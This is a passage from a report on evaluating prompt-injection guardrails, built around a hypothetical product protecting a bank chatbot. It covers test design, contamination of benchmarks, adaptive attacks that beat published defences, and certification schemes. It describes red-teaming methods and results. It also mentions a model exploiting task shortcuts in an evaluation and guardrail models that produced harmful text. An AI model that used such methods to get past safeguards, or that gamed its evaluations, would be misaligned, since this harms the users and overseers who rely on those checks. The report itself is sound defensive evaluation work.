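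A single miss makes a large difference. If Wardgate catches 298 of 299 attacks, its measured detection rate is 99.7%, but the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 1.6%, so the result supports only a claim of at least 98.4% detection. An evaluator who wants to allow for one miss has to plan for 473 attacks from the beginning.

| Misses allowed | Attacks needed to support 99% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 99.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 99.9% |
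| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

The protocol uses 773 attacks because, as the table shows, a guardrail that catches 99.9% of attacks would fail a 299-attack test about a quarter of the time by chance. Few vendors would agree to that. A guardrail that catches 99.5% would probably fail either test even though the vendor's claim is true. Its vendor could pay for a much larger test or advertise a lower figure, such as 98%.

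These numbers are valid only if the attacks are independent, so the variety of the pool matters more than its size. Suppose someone writes 20 attacks and has a language model reword each one 40 times. The set now contains 800 messages, but if Wardgate can detect the idea behind an attack, it will probably catch all 40 versions. The evaluator may have learned little more than they would from 20 attacks, and catching all 20 leaves an upper bound of 14% on the miss rate.

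The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the pool, sent by an attacker who doesn't adapt to the results. Suppose Wardgate catches almost everything but always misses instructions laid out as a table of account codes. If the pool contains no such tables, Wardgate could pass with no misses. An attacker who changes the format after each block might find the gap in an afternoon, and every later attack could then succeed.

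### Registering a test that adapts

Tests with adaptive attacks matter most, but nobody can write out the attacks in advance, because each attempt depends on the response to the one before. The evaluator can leave the attacks open and pre-register what the attackers know, how many tries and how much time they have, and how the evaluator will score success. Item 3 of the protocol does this. The planted secrets make scoring easy, because a text search can check whether the chatbot's reply contains one.

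OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) recommends reporting much the same things. It does not mention pre-registration, but most of the items it lists could be included in a pre-registered plan. For a test of safeguards, an evaluator should report the configuration tested, the methods of attack, the effort allowed and the harness, which is the software that runs the attack and tracks its progress. The playbook's main principle is that the test should match the adversary. If a vendor claims that its product resists expert attackers, the evaluator should use the strongest credible attack within a defined budget.

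One of OpenAI's examples shows how much tools can add to expert testing. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the method automatically throughout long conversations. A tester who only typed one-off prompts could have badly underestimated the weakness.

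The budget can change the result just as much. In a separate UK AISI test of models' hacking skills, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Wardgate's evaluator should report the result as "with 50 tries per goal", since another 50 might succeed. OpenAI also warns that too large a budget can exaggerate a danger. This is a fair point, though OpenAI has an interest in making it because outsiders test its safeguards. If both sides agree on the budget before the test, neither can wait to see the score before calling the budget unrealistic.

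The plan should also define cheating. OpenAI reports that METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 at first suggested the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and discounting those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. The correction was sensible, but the reviewers made it after seeing the results. A similar question could easily come up with Wardgate. If a tester finds a planted secret on a forgotten test page without sending any attack through Wardgate, the evaluator needs a rule for whether that counts. Such a finding probably belongs in the penetration test.

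Even a well-planned adaptive test can refute the vendor's claim more easily than it can confirm it. If Wardgate stopped 99% of these attacks and the 300 goals were independent, the testers would reach seven or more goals only about 3% of the time, so seven successes would be good evidence against the claim. Zero successes wouldn't confirm it, because the goals aren't really independent. A tester who finds a trick for one will use it on the rest, so in the worst case the sample is closer to six testers than to 300 goals. The same formula then gives an upper bound of 39% on the share of similar testers who could break Wardgate. The result would still be useful, but it would show only that six skilled people failed within the budget.

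### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Registration has a longer record in other fields, where published results look very different with it than without it. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Around 2000, researchers began entering such trials in a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, where they had to name the main outcome in advance. About half of the later trials still found a benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which the researchers might have presented as the main result before registration.

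*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which a journal reviews and agrees to publish before the researchers collect any data. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers may prefer to repeat findings they doubt. But even among the registered reports that did not repeat earlier studies, only half got a positive result.

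Neither study was an experiment, so registration may not explain the whole difference. Standard care for heart patients had improved by 2000, which made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit. Psychologists who choose registered reports may also pick riskier hypotheses. Still, the gaps are very large, and the heart trials fit the pattern one would expect if researchers had previously chosen their main outcome after seeing the data.

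The psychology result depends on guaranteed publication as well as on the plan. A researcher who registers a study privately can still choose not to publish a disappointing result. For Wardgate, the promise in item 9 to publish is therefore as important as the thresholds. A full registered report would be stronger, because reviewers could object to a weak test before it ran, but Hofman and colleagues point out that someone has to find qualified reviewers. A vendor that plans to launch in a few months may not be able to wait for them.

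### A registered AI study and its deviations

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is a pre-registered study of how far the language models evaluated in papers lagged behind the best available at the time. The researchers registered a plan on the Open Science Framework, then used a language model to analyse 18,574 papers. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. This is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

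Most of the papers did not state when they ran their tests, so the plan assumed a delay of 180 days between testing and publication. The median gap would have been 14.84 points with no delay and 3.83 with a year's delay. Researchers who could choose the delay afterwards could therefore have made the gap almost four times as large by assuming no delay instead of a year. In the 746 papers that did state a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so the registered assumption may be too short. But because the assumption was registered in advance, readers know that the researchers did not choose it to produce the main result.

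Gringras and Salahshoor also report a prediction that failed. They expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to test models further behind the frontier, but found no significant difference.

They list many deviations from the protocol. They replaced the language model that extracts information from the papers with a cheaper one. The plan called for an independent third person to settle disagreements between the two human coders, but a language model directed by one of the coders settled them instead. This affected a headline figure, the share of abstracts that draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. The published figure is 52.5%, but relying on only one coder would have given 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder. They also dropped several registered analyses, and their list of smaller deviations is available only on request.

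The most worrying deviation was from the plan's stopping rule, which required the coders' agreement on which model each paper mainly tested to be at least 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A check during the study gave 0.896, so the study continued, but the actual figure was 0.681. Wardgate's evaluator could avoid this kind of mistake by having someone else, perhaps the bank, check the thresholds.

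Registration also did not make the study's main hypothesis test hard to pass. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that their test of whether papers lag behind the frontier at all was almost certain to succeed, and they tell readers to look at the size of the gap. A guardrail vendor could exploit the same weakness by registering an easy test and passing it. Buyers should check how hard the planned test was, as well as whether the evaluator followed the plan.

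In the study, only 18.4% of the papers with accessible full text gave the date of testing, and academic evaluations of guardrails could make the same omission. Journals publish slowly, so by the time a paper on Wardgate 2.4 appears, the vendor may be selling version 3. The researchers should release the results as a preprint, with the version and test dates in the abstract.

### Guidance from 2026

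Official guidance now recommends many of the same habits. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, issued *Best Practice*, a guide to automated tests of language models. It tells third-party evaluators to decide what they are measuring, and why, before they run anything, and to document any later changes to the test, the reasons for them and their effect on the results. It also tells them to compare automated scoring with human judgement on a sample of answers, and to consider keeping test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

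The guide can help with Wardgate's fixed test, but an evaluator will need something like OpenAI's playbook for the adaptive test, because the guide deliberately leaves out red teaming and tests of safeguards.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also summarises advice that members of the network have published separately. The French institute recommends working out first which results would change a decision. The bank could do this by writing down the detection rate below which it would refuse to buy Wardgate. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to be open about their aims and methods but to withhold sensitive details, such as working jailbreaks. Registering a hash of the attacks makes this easier.

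Carro and colleagues note that UK AISI reported using pre-registration in its own work in 2024, and that several sets of recommendations favour it but give little detail on how to do it. Reporting of AI tests in general is still poor. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that gathers results from many sources into a standard record. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

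The reporting framework includes pre-registration, but the tool mostly collects what evaluators have already published and leaves commitments made before a test to separate registries. A standard record can therefore help a reader find a plan only if the evaluator registered one.

Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half the cases. Some of those differences probably come from legitimate choices about prompts and settings. Without plans written before the tests, a reader can't tell those choices from ones an organisation made because it liked the score.

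## What independent tests of guardrails have found

Independent testers have evaluated dozens of guardrails, and their results differ so much that a single score is almost useless to a buyer. PIGuard, an open-source detector, caught 95% of attacks on one benchmark and 2% on another at the same false-positive rate. Much of the variation comes from the messages the testers chose and the data the makers trained their products on.

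### Seven tools out of thirteen

Palit and Woods found nine proprietary tools and asked their makers for trial or limited access. Only four offered free trials. Some vendors published so little technical documentation that the researchers had to work out a product's features from press releases. They reported results for all four open-source tools and three of the proprietary ones. The six missing products may well be worse, since a vendor that expects a good result has more reason to allow outside testing. Palit and Woods think that covering the whole market would require a bigger budget or a partner with enough standing to bring vendors in, such as MITRE, which already evaluates other security products.

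The test set had 379 attacks and 121 harmless messages, written for four imaginary applications. One was a personal-finance chatbot with access to customers' bank details, much like the chatbot that Wardgate is meant to protect. The tools classified each message twice, first alone and then preceded by the application's instructions.

| Tool | Attacks caught, message alone | False positives | Attacks caught, with instructions | False positives | Seconds per message, alone |
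| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lakera Guard | 50% | 6% | 71% | 14% | 0.07 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36% | 7% | 48% | 7% | 0.35 |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30% | 8% | 32% | 10% | 0.25 |
| LLM Guard (open source) | 60% | 12% | 56% | 36% | 1.6 |
| Vigil (open source) | 52% | 9% | 42% | 4% | 2.9 |
| Rebuff (open source) | 84% | 68% | timed out | timed out | 29 |
| LangKit similarity scanner (open source) | 22% | 10% | 45% | 15% | 0.04 |
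| LangKit canary scanner (open source) | 13% | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0.6 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, for comparison | 94% | 44% | 99% | 86% | 0.35 |

No product caught more than 71% of the attacks without also blocking most of the harmless messages. Palit and Woods rated Lakera Guard and LLM Guard the best overall. They also asked ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, a general chatbot, to spot malicious prompts. It would have blocked nearly half of a bank's genuine customers, and it had the highest accuracy only because three quarters of the messages were attacks.

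The scores also depended heavily on the source of the attacks. LLM Guard missed under 2% of those from the attack scanner Garak, but 88% of those from PromptMap, another automated tool.

The choice of harmless messages matters just as much. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. None of the three works for a guardrail vendor, and Britain's AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. In their jailbreak tests, Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the attacks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts, compared with 6% or 14% in Palit and Woods's tests. The product may have changed, but the harmless prompts were also much harder. Many were innocent requests that the researchers had wrapped in jailbreak language. Lakera could fairly reply that a guardrail should block customers who write this way. The bank has to decide whether it agrees before treating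 the 81.9% as a fault.

### Contamination

All the tools were more accurate on a public set of 662 messages from the company deepset than on the researchers' own messages. Palit and Woods suspected that some makers had trained their tools on the public set. A test is contaminated when the training data includes its messages or very similar ones, so the score partly measures memory.

Palit and Woods's evidence for contamination is mixed. About 60% of the public messages were harmless, compared with 24% of their own, so a tool that misses many attacks but rarely raises false alarms would be more accurate on the public messages even without contamination. LLM Guard's accuracy was 67% on Palit and Woods's messages and 76% on the public ones, but its detection rate was lower on the public ones, at 41% compared with 60%. Detection rates were higher on the public messages for Lakera Guard (71% compared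 with 50%) and Calypso (44% compared with 30%). Those two results are consistent with contamination, but Palit and Woods acknowledge that the public attacks may also have been easier.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. It left out commercial services because their terms restrict such testing. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but it judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. The public prompts included about 500 harmless messages and the new ones only ten, but this explains little of the gap, since the published figures imply that accuracy on attacks alone fell from about 90% to about a third.

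Contamination could produce a gap like that, but Young says the study can't prove it did. The margin of error on the new prompts is about eight percentage points, so chance can't explain a 57-point fall, though a difference in difficulty could. The public attacks mostly ask for something openly harmful, whereas the new ones sound like ordinary business or research questions. Young also wrote the new prompts, and may have favoured styles that seemed likely to succeed. Some of the labels are debatable. One printed example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and many people would want a guardrail to allow it.

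More than half of the harmful requests in Waibl and colleagues' content test were new. They kept only requests that were plainly harmful or plainly harmless, and used Qwen3Guard's strict mode, which counts "controversial" requests as harmful. Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. The model can evidently recognise undisguised requests it hasn't seen before, so disguise probably explains more of Young's gap than memorisation does. This should not reassure buyers much, because real attackers disguise their requests.

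Young concludes that the size of this gap should be the main measure of a guardrail. That seems wrong, because a guardrail that guessed at random would have no gap. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, but it classified only 56.2% of the public prompts and 49.7% of the new ones correctly. Buyers should look at the score on new attacks together with the false-positive rate. In more than a tenth of their responses, Granite Guardian and a model from NVIDIA answered the request instead of classifying it, and sometimes wrote the harmful text.

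*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) has more direct evidence of contamination, because PIGuard's makers published its training data. Liu tested 15 detectors on three public benchmarks. BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate AI agents at work, and the detector reads their tool outputs, such as calendar entries and order records. For each benchmark, Liu set each detector's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts, then counted the attacks it caught. The last column shows false positives at the default cut-off.

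| Detector | BIPIA attacks caught | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged by default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 texts from BIPIA. None of the attacks that Liu used for the BIPIA score were among them, so PIGuard had not memorised those attacks. But PIGuard had learned what BIPIA attacks look like from training attacks that came from the same source as the test attacks and appeared in the same kinds of email and table.

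A second comparison supports this. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of text inside a product record. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records whose attack was in its training data and 55.8% of those whose attack was not. Training on an attack's wording therefore didn't help PIGuard catch it in a different context, so an evaluator who only searches the training data for exact copies of the test messages could miss the kind of contamination that matters most.

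Independent testers can miss links between their test data and a guardrail's training. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a 2025 post from mozilla.ai, describes tests of open guardrails on indirect prompt injection. According to Liu, the tests used BIPIA's email and table tasks, and mozilla.ai concluded from them that PIGuard detects such attacks effectively. That test data was not independent of PIGuard's training, even though the testers had no part in making PIGuard.

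The model used to write a test can also contaminate it. Waibl and colleagues used a model from the company Mistral to generate some of their harmful requests, and another Mistral model then scored highest by a wide margin, at about 97%. They suspected that it was recognising the style of a model from the same company. After they had a different model paraphrase the generated requests, the top scorer fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. If Wardgate's evaluator uses an AI model to write attacks, that model should not be from the same family as the one inside Wardgate.

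A whole class of products can fail on unfamiliar documents. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested 11 prompt-injection guards on legal contracts with planted instructions and found none of them usable. Some flagged nearly every contract and others almost none, and no guard clearly beat a simple list of suspicious word patterns. Horizon-Labs' detector, the best performer in Liu's agent tests, ranked highest here too, but it mostly detected edits to the contract, hostile or not. A bank that wants to screen mortgage documents with Wardgate should therefore test it on that kind of document.

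### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

All of these tests used attacks that the testers had fixed in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defences. They got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most. The creators of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

A fixed list of attacks can therefore show that a guardrail is weak but not that it is strong. If Wardgate misses 30% of a list of old attacks, it will do at least as badly against someone who studies it. If it misses none, the bank has learned only that Wardgate stops people who copy old attacks. This is still useful, because many attackers do copy old attacks, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power.

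A defence that stops about 95% of attacks on the first attempt can still fail in most cases when the attacker gets a hundred attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so some attacks apparently stay blocked however often the attacker tries.

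An adaptive attack doesn't have to be expensive. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, had an AI model rewrite each attack over six rounds, and told it only how often the previous version had succeeded. They tried this on ten defences. With an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the results for three filters were:

| Filter | Success rate of the fixed attack | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
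| --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

PIGuard looks best of the three in the first column, but ProtectAI looks best in the second, so a fixed list may not even rank products correctly. The filters were still worth having, since the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time against the same agent with no defence.

A weak filter can look effective if the agent's own model already resists the attack. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so every filter would have looked excellent. Evaluators should always publish results with and without the guardrail side by side. Results also depend on the user's request. PIGuard let through 17.3% of the adaptive attacks when the user had spelled out the whole task, and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document asked.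 In the second case, an attacker's instruction looks much like the document's legitimate contents.

### Do newer designs hold up better?

Some newer defences assume that the model will sometimes be fooled, so they put fixed rules between it and its tools instead of trying to recognise attacks. An agent might be free to read a bill but unable to pay anyone the user hasn't named. Researchers call these defences "out-of-band" because the rules operate outside the text that an attacker can add to.

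Narisetty and colleagues tested a guardrail called Progent on simulated banking, messaging and office tasks, with a small open model as the agent. They ran the study three times. Without a defence, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time on average. Progent cut this to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack aimed at Progent's weakest part, the language model that updates its rules, and this attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

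Narisetty and colleagues say their supposedly better attack may have succeeded less often simply because it was weak. They think that disguising the malicious request as routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out. The study used one attack template and eight user tasks in each of three settings, and in the office setting no attack succeeded even without Progent. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, also builds security tools on the same principle as Progent. Ma and colleagues used a stronger attack on a different agent, and it succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time. That rate is higher but still far below the rates for the filters, so the two studies together are fair evidence that out-of-band rules are harder to get round than filters.

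The rules also stop useful work. In the LaunchSafe study, the agent completed 45.2% of its tasks under attack without Progent and 27.1% with it, and using Progent required about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The loss varies with the product and the agent. Ma and colleagues found that Progent reduced the share of tasks completed by at most seven percentage points when there was no attack, whereas a similar system, DRIFT, reduced it by 25 points on Claude Haiku 4.5. Two filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half.

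CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, was the most effective defence that Ma and colleagues tested, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar result from a rerun of CaMeL. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. That paper presents a rival design, so its authors had some reason to stress CaMeL's effect on task completion. Ma and colleagues also have ties to the defences they tested, since some of these researchers helped to create PIGuard, DRIFT and ROPE. This makes their poor results for PIGuard more convincing and their good results for ROPE slightly less so.

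On this evidence, the newer designs are better at stopping harmful actions, though nobody has yet attacked them as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked the older ones. They help much less when the harm is in the text itself. If the bank's chatbot only answers questions, a planted instruction might make it give a customer the wrong account number. A fixed rule would have no action to block, so the bank would still need a filter such as Wardgate. If the chatbot can also move money, the bank should put fixed rules on payments and not rely on Wardgate to catch every attack.

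### Tests run by vendors

Many public comparisons of guardrails come from companies whose own products are included. In the *Prompt Security Leaderboard*, GuardionAI's ModernGuard ranks first with an F1 score of 86.3%, twice that of the next product. The rows for Lakera, ProtectAI, Meta and Alibaba are blank. The leaderboard does not name its operator. GuardionAI may run it, and the title alone does not show that the firm Prompt Security does.

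F1 is an average of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are real, weighted towards the lower of the two. The leaderboard also publishes the underlying error rates. It doesn't state what share of the test messages were attacks, but the four sets of rates are consistent only if the share was a little under 60%. On that test set, a product that blocked every message would have an F1 score of about 73% and rank second.

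| Product | Attacks caught | False positives | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModernGuard | 84.6% | 16.3% | 86.3% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 27.9% | 2.4% | 43.0% |
| Google Model Armor | 10.7% | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 5.7% | 0.3% | 10.8% |
| Imaginary product that blocks everything | 100% | 100% | about 73% |

ModernGuard's lead looks much less attractive at the bank's rate of 1,000 attacks per million messages, because it would wrongly flag about 163,000 harmless messages while catching 846 attacks. The AWS product would catch only 57 attacks but wrongly flag about 3,000 messages. A fair comparison would first adjust every product to the same false-positive rate. The rivals might then catch many more attacks, or ModernGuard many fewer.

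The table is still of some use to the bank because, if its figures are right, three well-known products missed most of a particular set of attacks at ordinary settings. That is believable for Azure's product at least, since Palit and Woods also found that it missed more than half. But the leaderboard omits the sample size, test date and product versions, and any information on whether GuardionAI had trained ModernGuard on similar attacks. The blank rows aren't evidence about those products, because the operator may not have tested them yet or a licence may forbid publishing the results.

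Guardrails AI (2025) did publish its comparison, the *AI Guardrails Index*, under its own name, and at launch it described itself as "a top performer across multiple benchmarks". In the index's jailbreak table, the company's own detector scores 0.8118 and Claude 3 Haiku, a general chatbot model, scores 0.8101. That difference is too small to rank them without error margins. The detector was also about 35 times as fast, which is a more informative difference. Waibl and colleagues credit the index as one of the few earlier comparisons to report speed, but note that the company's products rank first in most categories.

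A vendor can also quote an outsider's test selectively. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* announced that IBM's models held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a benchmark from the European Commission's research centre. This is better evidence than a vendor's results on its own test, because IBM did not design GuardBench. However, 35 of the benchmark's 40 datasets already existed, so the models may have been trained on some of that data. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, one of IBM's top three models on GuardBench, judged about half of Young's new prompts correctly. Both results could be accurate, but IBM had reason to publicise only the GuardBench ranking.

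### Agent monitors and governance platforms

Tests of filters can't show whether a product will notice an agent misusing its tools. The mozilla.ai post comes closer because it also reports tests of open guardrails on faulty function calls, the structured commands an agent sends to its tools. Some of the guardrails showed promise against prompt injection, but they left critical gaps in checking the calls. This isn't surprising, since most guardrail models are trained on an agent's inputs and outputs, not on the steps in between. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes a test in which planted text is meant to make an agent abandon its task for another. Such a test would suit a product advertised as monitoring every step.

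None of these studies tested a governance platform, and the World Privacy Forum's review did not sample commercial ones. A bank that wants to check such a platform's claims would probably have to commission its own test.

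## Findings tables and pass badges

An evaluator who has tested Wardgate can publish the results in two main forms. A findings table lists each claim, how the evaluator tested it and what happened, including the failures. A pass badge is a seal, certificate or logo that shows only that a product met some standard. PIGuard, which caught 95% of attacks on one benchmark and 2% on another, could have earned a badge from an evaluator who ran only the first benchmark.

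### The nine columns

A full table begins with the claim, worded as the vendor and evaluator agreed before the test. The version and settings come next. The Evaluation Cards project found that most published AI results omit a setting needed to repeat the test. The type of test, sample size and result follow. The result needs an interval, the range of true rates that fits the data reasonably well, because no misses in 20 attacks is much weaker evidence than 3 misses in 773. A severity rating helps the reader distinguish minor problems from disastrous ones.

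The vendor's response has its own column so that the vendor can dispute a finding without changing it. The retest result goes beside the original result, so buyers can see whether a repair worked.

The last column records what the evaluator withheld and why. For example, an evaluator might withhold a working attack because the vendor has not yet fixed the flaw it exploits. METR included a similar table in its assessment of research at Anthropic, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what was withheld, so the column can't always be complete.

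The table below gives invented results for the tests of Wardgate. Its nine columns run down the page, so each finding reads from top to bottom.

| | Fixed attacks | Harmless messages | Adaptive attacks | Administrator console |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Claim** | Stops at least 99% of single attempts | Blocks at most 1% | Stops at least 99% of attacks, with 50 tries at each | Only administrators can change the rules |
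| **Version** | 2.4, default cut-off | 2.4, default cut-off | 2.4, default cut-off | 2.4 |
| **Test** | Pre-registered, each message sent once | Pre-registered, each message sent once | Pre-registered, six testers | Penetration test, two testers, ten days |
| **Sample** | 773 attacks | 5,000 messages | 300 goals | Two invented banks |
| **Result** | 770 caught (99.6%, lower bound 99.0%): supported | 61 blocked (1.2%, interval 0.9% to 1.6%): not supported | 41 goals reached (14%, interval 4% to 24%): refuted | An ordinary account could switch off the filter: refuted |
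| **Severity** | None | Medium | High | High |
| **Vendor's response** | Accepts | Argues that 20 of the 61 looked like fraud | Added a rule in 2.4.1 | Repaired in 2.4.1 |
| **Retest** | Not repeated | 2.4.1 blocked 74 of 5,000 new messages (1.5%) | Testers reached 22 of 300 new goals on 2.4.1 (7%) | Attack failed on 2.4.1 |
| **Withheld** | Attack texts, for use in later tests | Message texts, because real customers wrote them | Attacks that still work | Nothing |

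The evaluator treated each tester as one observation when calculating the interval for the adaptive attacks. Treating all 300 goals as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow range of 10% to 18%. The test on harmless messages neither supported nor refuted the 1% claim, since the true rate could be just under 1%. Version 2.4.1 blocked slightly more harmless messages than 2.4 did, which could be chance or a side effect of the new rule.

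A certification scheme that required only 99% detection on a fixed test would have given Wardgate 2.4 its badge.

### Two products with the same badge

Suppose a scheme awards its badge to any guardrail that catches at least 90% of 1,000 attacks. The test contains 900 published attacks, which anyone can download, and 100 new ones that the evaluator wrote. Two products each catch 910 attacks.

| | Published attacks caught | New attacks caught | Total caught |
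| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product A | 819 of 900 (91%) | 91 of 100 (91%) | 910 of 1,000 |
| Product B | 900 of 900 (100%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 910 of 1,000 |

Product B may have learned the published attacks in training. Because the test used only 100 new attacks, B's true detection rate on that kind of attack could be from about 5% to 18%, still far below A's range of 84% to 96%.

Which product is better depends on the attacks the bank receives. If a share x of them are new, A catches 91% whatever x is, while B catches 100% − 90% × x. The two are equal only when x is 10%, the share in the test. If attackers only copy old attacks, B is better. If half the attacks are new, B catches only 55%, and an attacker who discovers this weakness will send only new ones.

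No pass mark for the total can separate the two products. The scheme could instead require at least 80% on each kind of attack, which B would fail. The scheme would then have to pay for new attacks every year, because an attack is no longer new once vendors have seen it.

### What existing certificates attest

Many of the badges on a guardrail vendor's website are unrelated to detection rates. In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant examines a company's controls over its information systems against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. A Type II report covers whether the controls worked over a stated period. A typical control might be removing people's access within a day of their leaving the company. Wardgate's vendor could have an excellent SOC 2 report even if its guardrail missed half of all attacks. In October 2026 the AICPA opened a consultation on revising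 the criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company needs a documented system for handling AI risks throughout a product's life, and accredited auditors return for surveillance checks. A companion standard, summarised in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), sets competence and impartiality requirements for certifiers. Even a competent, impartial certifier is still assessing the vendor's management, and neither standard sets a minimum detection rate for a guardrail.

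AIUC-1 comes closest to a product test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it for AI agents in 2025. It has more than 50 controls. AIUC attacks the agent with prompt injections and tries to make it leak data or misuse its tools, and it repeats the technical tests every quarter between yearly audits.

| Scheme | What the auditor examines | What a buyer might wrongly infer |
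| --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 Type II | The company's controls over a past period | The product stops attacks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's system for managing AI | The system produces a low failure rate |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent and the team that runs it | Every agent and version the vendor sells has passed |

The advertising encourages such inferences. BSI, an auditor, offers on its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* to help companies demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". What counts as enough differs greatly between a bank and a restaurant booking service.

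In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser considers the certificate useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls, but notes that vendors have a lot of freedom over what they submit, because the standard doesn't define an AI agent, and that they choose their own auditor. Documents alone can satisfy some controls on safety and harm to society. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions, tools and data the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

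He is mainly concerned that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to certificate holders. He compares this to credit-rating agencies, whose fees from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money by insuring bad agents. This gives them an incentive to be careful, though probably a weak one while few customers have made claims.

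Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says AIUC also helps companies fix gaps before testing them. Schellman does not consult for the companies it audits. Its chief executive, Desai (2026), argues in *Schellman CEO* that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls under review. AIUC's role seems to need the same scrutiny. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

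### The allegations against Delve

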